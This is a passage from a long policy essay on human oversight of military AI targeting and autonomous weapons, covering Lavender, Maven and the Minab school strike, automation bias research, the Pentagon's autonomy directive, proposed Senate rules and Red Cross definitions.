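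People inside the armed forces have better access, but that may not be enough. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 was directing the batteries, yet he didn't have their mode in mind. A display reading "next launcher to ready will fire" might have prevented the shot. An inspector who visits once a year is unlikely to know whether a weapon will wait if its commander can't tell at a glance.

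Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the government awards a contract. It argues that a weapon's design largely determines how people can oversee it in the field, so reviewers should see the design choices while they can still influence them. During certification, a reviewer with access to the software could check whether it has an automatic mode, who can switch it on, whether the switch leaves a record and what happens when the link fails. The reviewer could also jam a test drone before and after its operator has selected a target, and see what it does.

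A certificate would describe the weapon only as it was when tested, so it couldn't show which mode a crew chose two years later. If only software makes the weapon wait for human consent, an update could remove that requirement without changing anything an inspector can see. The certificate should therefore lapse whenever the maker changes the code that controls firing.

Investigators can sometimes work out afterwards what happened. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged that it could not have got such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. Investigators cannot count on such help from an enemy, or from an army with something to hide.

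Drones make this harder, because an attack drone usually destroys itself along with any record on board. The encrypted record that Gubrud proposes would have to be kept elsewhere, most obviously at the operator's station. That could work for a drone that requests approval by radio, since the request and the reply both pass through the station. If the drone attacked without a link, the station would have no record of approval for that attack. Inspectors could treat the missing record as evidence, provided they knew about the attack and could tell whether the operator had approved the target before the link failed.

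## When a person approves what software proposes

Targeting software runs at a headquarters among the people who use it, so it can usually request their approval, whereas a drone that loses its radio link may be unable to. The software lists people or places to attack and then stops. No aircraft or missile unit gets an order until somebody approves a target, so no attack happens if nobody responds. This is a consent gate, and a clearer example of the pause sense of "semi-autonomous" than any missile. It also appears to meet the Pentagon's test, since a person selects each target from those the software has proposed.

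An officer who approves 500 proposals in a row may have examined each one, or she may have just pressed the button while talking to a colleague. Her approvals are decisions only if she would have refused a bad proposal. To do that, she needs enough time and grounds for refusing. Her superiors could also make it hard for her to refuse if they expect a certain number of strikes by evening.

### Twenty seconds for each target

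The best-known claim that approval had become a formality concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported it in April 2024, citing unnamed sources. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the program marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Fortune (2024) notes that Israel had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. The army had therefore changed whom it would kill as well as how it found them.

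According to an extract from Abraham's report published by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why the program had picked somebody, or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

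According to a column in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024), the army replied that the program's data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Readers can't tell from directives what officers did in the first weeks of a war, or from one source's routine what the whole army did. But the two accounts are compatible on who decided. Someone who looks at a name for 20 seconds and then authorises a bombing has made the decision, in the sense that the bombing would not have gone ahead without their approval. The army could truthfully say that a human approved every target even if every approval took 20 seconds.

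What the officer checked matters more than how long the check took. Abraham reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. It might mark a man who had the same name as a Hamas member, or who had inherited a militant's phone number. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. However long it took, checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss every man marked by mistake.

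According to Abraham, nobody was required to go through the evidence. Twenty seconds could be enough if somebody else had already done so and the officer only had to confirm that nothing had changed.

The length of the list helps explain why. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Reviewing each name for two hours would take 74,000 hours, a year's work for 37 people. An army that wants a long list quickly must either assign that many reviewers or accept less checking.

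### Following a computer's advice

A reviewer with time and evidence may still accept whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call this habit automation bias, and it is why Sharkey rejects weapons that propose a target for a human to approve.

Sharkey's evidence includes an experiment by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot. In the early 2000s she tested an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When an urgent new target appeared, the operator had to choose which missile to send, with help from a computer. Operators became significantly less accurate when the computer gave them a wrong recommendation to approve. The software is now two decades old, but the experiment isolated the act of approving a computer's recommendation. The operators had full authority to refuse, and often didn't refuse when they should have.

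Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's revision of its directive, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants answered, some saw a suggestion that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system. They could then change their answers.

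In Horowitz and Kahn's study, how readily people deferred to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also influenced them. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an armed force's reviewers more trusting without teaching them enough to notice when the software is wrong.

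These were members of the public with nothing at stake. Some of the best evidence about professionals comes from medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

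Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, while the group given sound advice scored 85%. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, more than 12 minutes per case, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

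The results of the two medical experiments undermine the idea that a trained person with a few minutes to spare will usually catch the machine's mistakes. But neither experiment measures what an intelligence officer would do. A radiologist, for instance, can look at the same image the computer used, while an officer may see only a name and a score.

When software is more accurate than its reviewer, she will be right more often if she always agrees with it than if she relies on her own judgment. But according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An analyst who accepted all its answers would have made about 40 mistakes in every 100 objects instead of 16. Those figures are too old to describe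 the software today. A better version would make fewer mistakes, but its users would also get less practice at spotting them.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

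Maven can "support" a strike in several ways. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is made by Palantir, an American software company. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, and staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that this has cut hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. So in a strike that Maven supported, the software may have suggested the target, or an analyst may have picked it years earlier and used Maven only to assign an aircraft.

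If one officer had approved all 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, he or she could have spent an average of about 86 seconds on each. Over the whole month, the average rises to a little over three minutes.

This proves little, because nobody outside the armed forces knows how many people were approving targets. With ten approvers on duty around the clock, each would have had more than 14 minutes per target, and with 50, more than an hour. The figure of 1,000 covers the joint campaign, so some of the approvers were Israeli. A commander might also have signed for a whole list at once, in which case dividing the day by the number of targets doesn't measure how long anyone spent on an approval.

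The calculation also leaves out the work done before the war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that analysts have built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers would also have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Twenty reviewers on duty throughout those 48 hours could have spent nearly an hour on each of 1,000 targets. An approval lasting a few seconds would then be the final step in a long review.

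The 86 seconds shouldn't be compared with the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. The 20 seconds comes from an Israeli source who described how long a check took and what it involved. The 86 seconds is only an average from the American case, and no one has said that any officer worked at that pace.

If software speeds up planning but not review, it produces more proposals, and each gets less attention unless the armed forces add reviewers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional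 hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough for control.

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut back some of the work that made human approval meaningful. A programme it launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risk to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* reports that Central Command's team of ten specialists in civilian harm shrank to one full-time employee before the war. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Officers still had to pause and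 approve each attack, but they had fewer colleagues who might advise against it.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody put up a fence to separate them, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink, according to Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported in March that, according to preliminary findings, Central Command used those records to work out the coordinates for the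 strike.

Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list, though many people initially blamed AI. They say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site of the kind analysts choose long in advance. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the site as part of an AI-generated target list, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Albergotti's version fits better with what has come out since. In a letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, cites reports that an analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019 but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. If so, the building was on the list years before the war, though Maven may still have handled it on the day of the strike.

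The software had flagged the bad data, so bad data isn't the whole explanation. Sources told CNN in July that the database used for developing targets automatically warned users when a record was out of date and needed checking. A target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list, and senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings, including the site in Minab. Two of the sources told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*) that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

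The outdated record was a more basic fault than the rush. With an accurate record, even a hurried commander would probably not have ordered the strike, because the entry would have identified the building as a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. With the old record but no rush, the outcome is less certain. A commander who heeded the warning would have sent the entry back to the analysts, and satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the yard. But the reviewers who revalidated the building in earlier years were not rushing to start a war, and they also approved it. The rush mattered because it led commanders to override the one safeguard that might have exposed the error in time.

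The hurry had also affected the data. According to Harici's summary of the CNN report, analysts could not update thousands of records before the war began, so they started with moving targets and sites that threatened American forces. Fixed sites came last, and some of their records were more than ten years old. An analyst had noted the changes on the ground in Minab, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database.

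People can approve a bad target without being misled by software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His approval was not a formality, because he had weighed all the information he had, and all of it supported firing.

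Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped him. Albergotti similarly argues that AI could have prevented the strike in Minab, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Both are probably right about the technology. But commanders had a warning about the records behind the Minab strike and went ahead anyway, so they might have done the same after a second warning.

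CNN's sources say the system displayed a warning and let a senior officer continue. A designer could instead have the database keep any out-of-date record off the strike list until an analyst confirms that the record is still correct. Without that confirmation, the commander's approval would have no effect. This would put a consent gate on the evidence as well as on the attack. Commanders would reasonably object that they might need to hit an old target in an emergency, such as a missile launcher about to fire. The database could allow that if the officer had to record a reason for each target. It shouldn't let an officer dismiss the warnings for a whole list with a single click.

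Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither accepted blame directly nor released the Pentagon's findings. Cohen reported that Central Command had held an initial report since April, and that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that would almost always follow such a strike. An official told Cohen that the Pentagon's inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Until the findings are public, it isn't possible to say how many records carried warnings, or whether the commander who approved the site saw its warning separately or as one of hundreds.

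### Counting the software as a weapon

Neither Lavender nor Maven carries a warhead, so the Pentagon's rules for weapons may not apply to them. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose counting the software that directs weapons, which would extend the rules to programs used at a headquarters.

They argue that this only follows the logic of the existing directive, which defines a weapon's autonomy by what a human does, not by what the weapon is made of. If a program chooses the target and the moment to strike, the drone that carries out the order does the less important part. They also point to June's presidential memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires the AI systems themselves to be controllable. A definition that covered only munitions would leave the layer that makes the choice outside those safeguards. They want the United States to start experimenting with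 autonomy now, not to slow the military down, and they want the software tested as it takes on more.

The proposal is hard to apply to software that waits for approval. Maven proposes targets and people approve them, so it does not select and engage targets without further human intervention and is not an autonomous weapon by Bondar and Mande's own definition. At most, Maven and the missiles it helps direct would together be a semi-autonomous weapon, which would be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

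Elsewhere in the paper they go further and would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would certainly cover Maven. It might also cover a program that schedules tanker aircraft or translates intercepted phone calls, because a mistake in either could lead to a death. If the senior officials had to review all such programs, they would have little time for the ones that choose targets. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes particular people or places for attack.

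A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. Calling the program a weapon wouldn't excuse anyone who used it badly, though someone who holds this view might worry that it would encourage officers to blame the software. Soldiers remain responsible for what they shoot with a rifle, which is also a weapon. Classifying the software as a weapon would determine who has to test it and approve its use.

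Others may think the current directive needs no change. Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted it to adapt to new technologies. But if the Pentagon already counts a server that directs a drone as part of the weapon system, adding a sentence that says so to the next version would easily resolve the question.

None of this would have saved the school. The fault lay with a database, which is not an agent that selects targets, and with the officers who overrode its warnings. Rules about the age of records would have been more useful than a new definition of a weapon.

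The definition could also encourage armies to use empty approvals. Suppose an army has software that can choose targets and send orders to drones by itself. Used that way, the software is an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval. If an officer sits at a screen and presses "approve" every 20 seconds, the software no longer fits the definition, although the same attacks go ahead. The army would have a reason to keep the officer there, but no reason to give her information about the attacks she approves.

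The Pentagon could close this gap by testing the officer with planted mistakes, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends for reviewers. If she approved most of them, the Pentagon could treat the software as selecting the targets and send it for senior review.

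## What American officials, legislators and companies say

Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the army to keep an officer in the loop. If senior officials approved, a weapon's software could choose targets by itself. Yet Pentagon officials have said for years that American policy requires a human in the loop.

### A requirement that isn't in the directive

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human.

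Gregory Allen answered both men in 2022, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He called Pelini "simply wrong", because neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained that requirement.

Murray's remark is easier to defend. He was describing where he would "draw the line", which he thought was "well within our current policies", and a general can be stricter than policy requires while still complying with it. But the news outlet that reported his remarks called the requirement official policy, which Allen denied.

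Pelini may have been right about what soldiers could do but wrong to cite department policy as the reason. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2021 Pentagon press release saying that, for small drones, the rules of engagement "still require a human in the loop". Rules of engagement are orders about when forces may fire, and commanders can make them stricter than the directive. But Pelini was responsible for what the military would develop, and the directive exempts many defensive weapons of the kind he worked on from senior review. An officer who shared his belief might therefore never have asked for a weapon he was free to build.

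Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that his office deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which he takes to mean an informed human decision before anyone uses force. He adds that many people inside the Pentagon had believed the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons altogether.

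Other officials have said that people will not always be in the loop. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to act fast enough. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

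### Whether both sides can be right

A Defense Department official repeated the claim in June 2026, telling NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official also said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not list them.

If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the statement is false, because the directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. The statement is also wrong about past practice. According to Hawley, a Patriot in automatic mode fired the missile that killed Lieutenant White in 2003, although nobody had meant to fire.

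The statement can be true if the loop includes the decision to deploy the weapon. Horowitz distinguishes a tactical loop, which covers the individual attack, from an operational loop, in which somebody always authorises the use of force, approves the mission and sends the forces. He finds human judgement at two points even when the Phalanx gun fires by itself, because a commander has authorised its use to protect the ship and an operator has switched it to automatic. People who say that a human is always in the loop, meaning the operational one, therefore don't contradict those who say that the directive requires no human in the tactical loop.

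This reconciles the two claims, but it means the official's assurance would rule out little more than a weapon that sent itself into battle. Horowitz imagines a future version of the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. A commander authorises it to attack enemy bombers in a war zone, and the aircraft fires at bombers as it identifies them. Horowitz counts the commander's order as the human judgement. The aircraft would be autonomous in the Pentagon sense because nobody has chosen any particular bomber, but the official could still say that a human was in the loop.

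Others define "in the loop" more narrowly. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has described a person who only gives the initial order as "out of the loop". DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, uses the example of a car whose cruise control brakes for traffic to show how easily the answer changes with the task being considered. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, but on the loop for keeping a safe distance from the car in front, because the driver only watches the system do that.

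A senator or newspaper reader who hears that a human is "always in the loop" will probably imagine someone approving each strike. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". He may be right, but the confusion doesn't have to be deliberate. Horowitz attributes it to the organisation's size, saying that senior leaders will occasionally say things that aren't official policy. Pelini's mistake, if anything, held his own side back.

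### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the Pentagon promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In 2024 the White House barred government agencies from using AI intended to remove the human from those actions.

This wording is more useful than most because it names the functions. "Informing" covers work done before the president decides, such as judging whether an attack is under way, and "executing" covers what happens afterwards, such as passing on the order. The wording is less clear about which actions count as critical, and it doesn't specify what the person has to do, so an officer who forwards a computer's warning without checking it might meet the requirement. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward even here, but he thinks it arguably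 makes sense given the weapons' destructive power and the need to be clear that only the highest level decides.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower rule that would bar the military from using AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise. The table compares the two rules.

| Task given to software | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | 2026 Senate committee text |
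|---|---|---|
| Judging whether enemy missiles are on their way | Human in the loop, if critical to informing the president | Not covered |
| Deciding to launch | Reserved for the president | Banned |
| Passing the president's order to launch crews | Human in the loop, if critical | Not covered |
| Choosing targets for a nuclear strike | Unclear | Not covered |
| Carrying out an order to stop | Human in the loop, if critical | Not covered |

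The difference matters most in a false alarm. If software mistook a flock of birds for missiles and the president ordered a launch as a result, the launch would not break the Senate rule, because a person made the decision. The 2022 wording would at least put a person between the software and the president, though that person might have no information except the software's output.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

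### "Ultimate human responsibility"

The nuclear ban is a few lines in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the annual defence bill. Most of the section follows a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from one by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole defence bill to the Senate. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and what he saw as a lack of transparency (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

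Kelly's bill would require the military to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill defines this as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". The person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", and ensure that it complies with the law.

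An operator who could stop a weapon but never touches the controls would still have ultimate human responsibility, because the phrase requires only the ability to stop it. The phrase therefore describes a person on the loop, and the weapon doesn't have to wait for anyone's consent. Even that ability is required only "when appropriate given system design". A missile without a radio can't receive an order to stop, and its maker could argue that such an order is not appropriate to the design, which would make the rule weakest for the weapons that are hardest to control.

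Section 1647 would stop the Pentagon from abandoning reviews, testing and human judgement by rewriting its own policy. But it would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence", and it would let an approved weapon choose and attack targets by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore go too far when they write that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's order to revise the directive, by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain.

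The committee's bill also bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) treats this as essentially a ban, but whether it is one depends largely on what those levels require. The bill defines two levels, based on the danger if a weapon fails. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose moderate or high risk. Neither level specifies what an operator must judge or when. They mainly affect testing, since twelve requirements apply in full at Level 2 and only where relevant at Level 1.

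The committee kept one real pause by copying the directive's clause on weapons that reach their limits of time or area. That pause would become law, but it still wouldn't come before each attack.

### Missiles, target classes and software

Section 1647 would also change which weapons count as autonomous. It exempts weapons that home in on a target an operator has "individually designated", provided they don't have to discriminate among potential targets. This distinction is close to the one between Scharre's air-to-air missile, which has only the chosen aircraft in view, and Gubrud's anti-ship missile, which has to pick the right ship out of several and so would not qualify for the exemption.

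Under the Senate bill, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it uses terminal guidance to find "a target class designated by a human operator". The Pentagon's 2023 text had ruled out target classes. The maker of a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy could therefore argue that somebody designated the class "enemy radars" before launch and that the drone only guides itself to one. A critic could reply that terminal guidance means the last stretch of a flight, not hours of searching. That seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage, but the bill doesn't define terminal guidance. Changing "target class" to "target" would remove the maker's argument.

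The bill is stricter about targeting software than the directive is. It covers AI that helps validate a target or decide whether to engage one in lethal operations, which would probably include much of what Maven does. Before developing such software and again before fielding it, the Pentagon would have to verify that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The test for putting software at Level 2 is whether it uses private personal data or whether its failure would severely affect its mission. Unlike the test for weapons, it doesn't mention human life.

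The bill would also change the reviews. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve each system. Under the bill, a single under secretary, or somebody the defense secretary designates, would verify it after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, although the Arms Control Association describes the bill as codifying the existing process. A verification would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would have required the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon able to attack without human supervision before it entered service. It would also have required new tests after each significant software update. The committee assigned the same director to oversee tests, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's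 budget by two-thirds.

Another provision would help investigators by requiring the Pentagon to keep a central record of incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting systems. The record would include cases in which a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired, and failures in the interaction between people and machines that affected an operator's control. The order to bring the Patriot launchers to "ready" would have belonged in it. The record might also include the near misses that came before an accident, which armed forces seldom publish.

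The section ends with a broad exception for the rapid deployment of military AI "in a national security crisis" or a war, which is when most of these weapons would fire.

None of this is law, and the Senate committee's wording will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. Besides section 1647, the committee's bill includes section 1653, which sets requirements for human oversight of the use of force. The House armed services committee's version separately ordered updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally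 accompanies a compromise between the two chambers.

### What a company can forbid

The Senate provisions grew partly out of a contract dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The committee's text addresses both, though the Arms Control Association notes that it is less specific about surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

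The dispute was about future weapons, but American forces were already using Claude in operations. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that it was used in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Both they and NOTUS report that it was used on the first day of the war with Iran.

A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" may or may not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve, depending on what "fully" means. The Pentagon's definitions don't use the word. If "fully autonomous" means the same as the Pentagon's "autonomous", the ban doesn't cover the model, however quickly the officer approves the targets. Human Rights Watch also applies the term to weapons with only nominal human supervision, so under its usage the ban might cover the model if the officer approved targets every few seconds. A company and the Pentagon could therefore agree to the same wording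 and later disagree about whether a particular strike violated it.

A contract could instead forbid the military to let a model direct weapons "wherever law or policy requires human control". This clause would forbid very little, even though it sounds like a promise to keep a human in the loop, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon could also weaken the clause further by changing its own policy. A company that wanted a firm limit would have to specify that no weapon may act on the model's output until an operator has approved that particular target, and that the weapon must not act if the operator doesn't answer.

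Even a clause that precise doesn't settle how much responsibility the company has for a bad recommendation. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers are responsible for the actions of any AI system they create. Both can be right, since a commander is responsible for ordering a strike and a developer for building software that misleads commanders. But an officer who gets only a name and a score from the software can't correct the developer's mistakes, so she depends on the developer more than an officer who can see more information.

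### Dropping the phrase or making it law

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to stop talking about humans in, on or out of the loop. He argues that the words suggest continuous supervision of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles don't have. They also discourage officers from developing weapons that policy allows, he says, at a time when the military expects to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications.

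"Human in the loop" suggests continuous supervision because the phrase comes from engineering. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A control loop continuously measures something and corrects it, so a person who approves a target once and walks away isn't part of a loop in that sense.

DiNapoli also objects that "human in the loop" sets no standard for how good the person's involvement must be, and that it draws attention away from the people who design and test a system long before anyone fires it. He argues that it tempts policymakers to "slap a human in" and consider the problem solved. He fears cases like that of the officer who approves everything on her screen. He would replace the phrase with a standard of "meaningful human control", wording the US government has consistently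 opposed.

The argument for a law is that a president can easily have a directive changed. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war, and a statute would force a president who wanted to remove them to ask Congress first. Although Horowitz dislikes the term "human in the loop," he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

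Rounds's warning is a good reason not to write sensor types or software methods into a statute. It is a weaker argument against a rule about who must decide, because such a rule doesn't depend on how the machine works. The trouble with putting "human in the loop" into law is that the Pentagon already says it complies. Replacing the phrase with "appropriate human judgment" doesn't help much, since Congress would still have to say what is appropriate.

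The Senate committee came close to a better rule. Its bill defines a "decision to engage" as a determination by "a human official with weapons release authority" to authorise force against a validated target, but section 1647 uses the term only to describe which software it covers. Congress could require such a decision for each individual or specific group that a weapon attacks, and keep the exemption for defences against incoming missiles. A drone that lost its radio link could then finish an attack on a target somebody had chosen, but it couldn't look for a new one. Horowitz would presumably object that this gives up too much in a war with widespread jamming, though Gallego might accept the trade-off.

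## International definitions and proposed replacements

A commander might launch an armed drone with orders to destroy any tank of a particular model that it finds in a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. The drone attacks each tank without requesting human approval. Under the Pentagon's 2023 definitions it is autonomous, because a model of tank is too broad to be a specific target group. Some other governments have used definitions under which the same drone would not be autonomous. Two delegations could therefore agree to ban "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether the ban covered this drone.

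### The Red Cross and target profiles

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Most of the difficulty lies in the word "select", which the ICRC has used in different ways over time, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). In 2014 the ICRC listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target as separate functions. In 2015 it treated searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting, and in 2025 it proposed separating identification from selecting again.

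The organisation's 2021 position offers a more practical test. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it triggers a strike by itself when its sensors pick up something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user doesn't choose the specific target or know what it will be. The tank drone is clearly autonomous on this test, because the commander chose a profile and doesn't know which tanks will match it. A missile fired at one tank that a scout has found would normally fall outside the definition, even if it never pauses for human input, because a person chose that tank beforehand.

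By the same reasoning, the Red Cross has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari thinks selecting means choosing among alternatives by some criterion, whereas a typical mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it. For him, the standard example of autonomous target selection is a weapon sent to find a certain type of enemy vehicle in an area.

He also uses that example to raise a legal problem about timing. The law of war requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator of an autonomous weapon must do this in full before launch. He argues that nobody can, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, which the drone hasn't found at launch. The commander can verify that tanks of this model belong to the enemy, but not that the object the drone finds at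 minute 40 is one of them. The commander also can't finish weighing the likely harm to civilians, since that depends on where the tank is.

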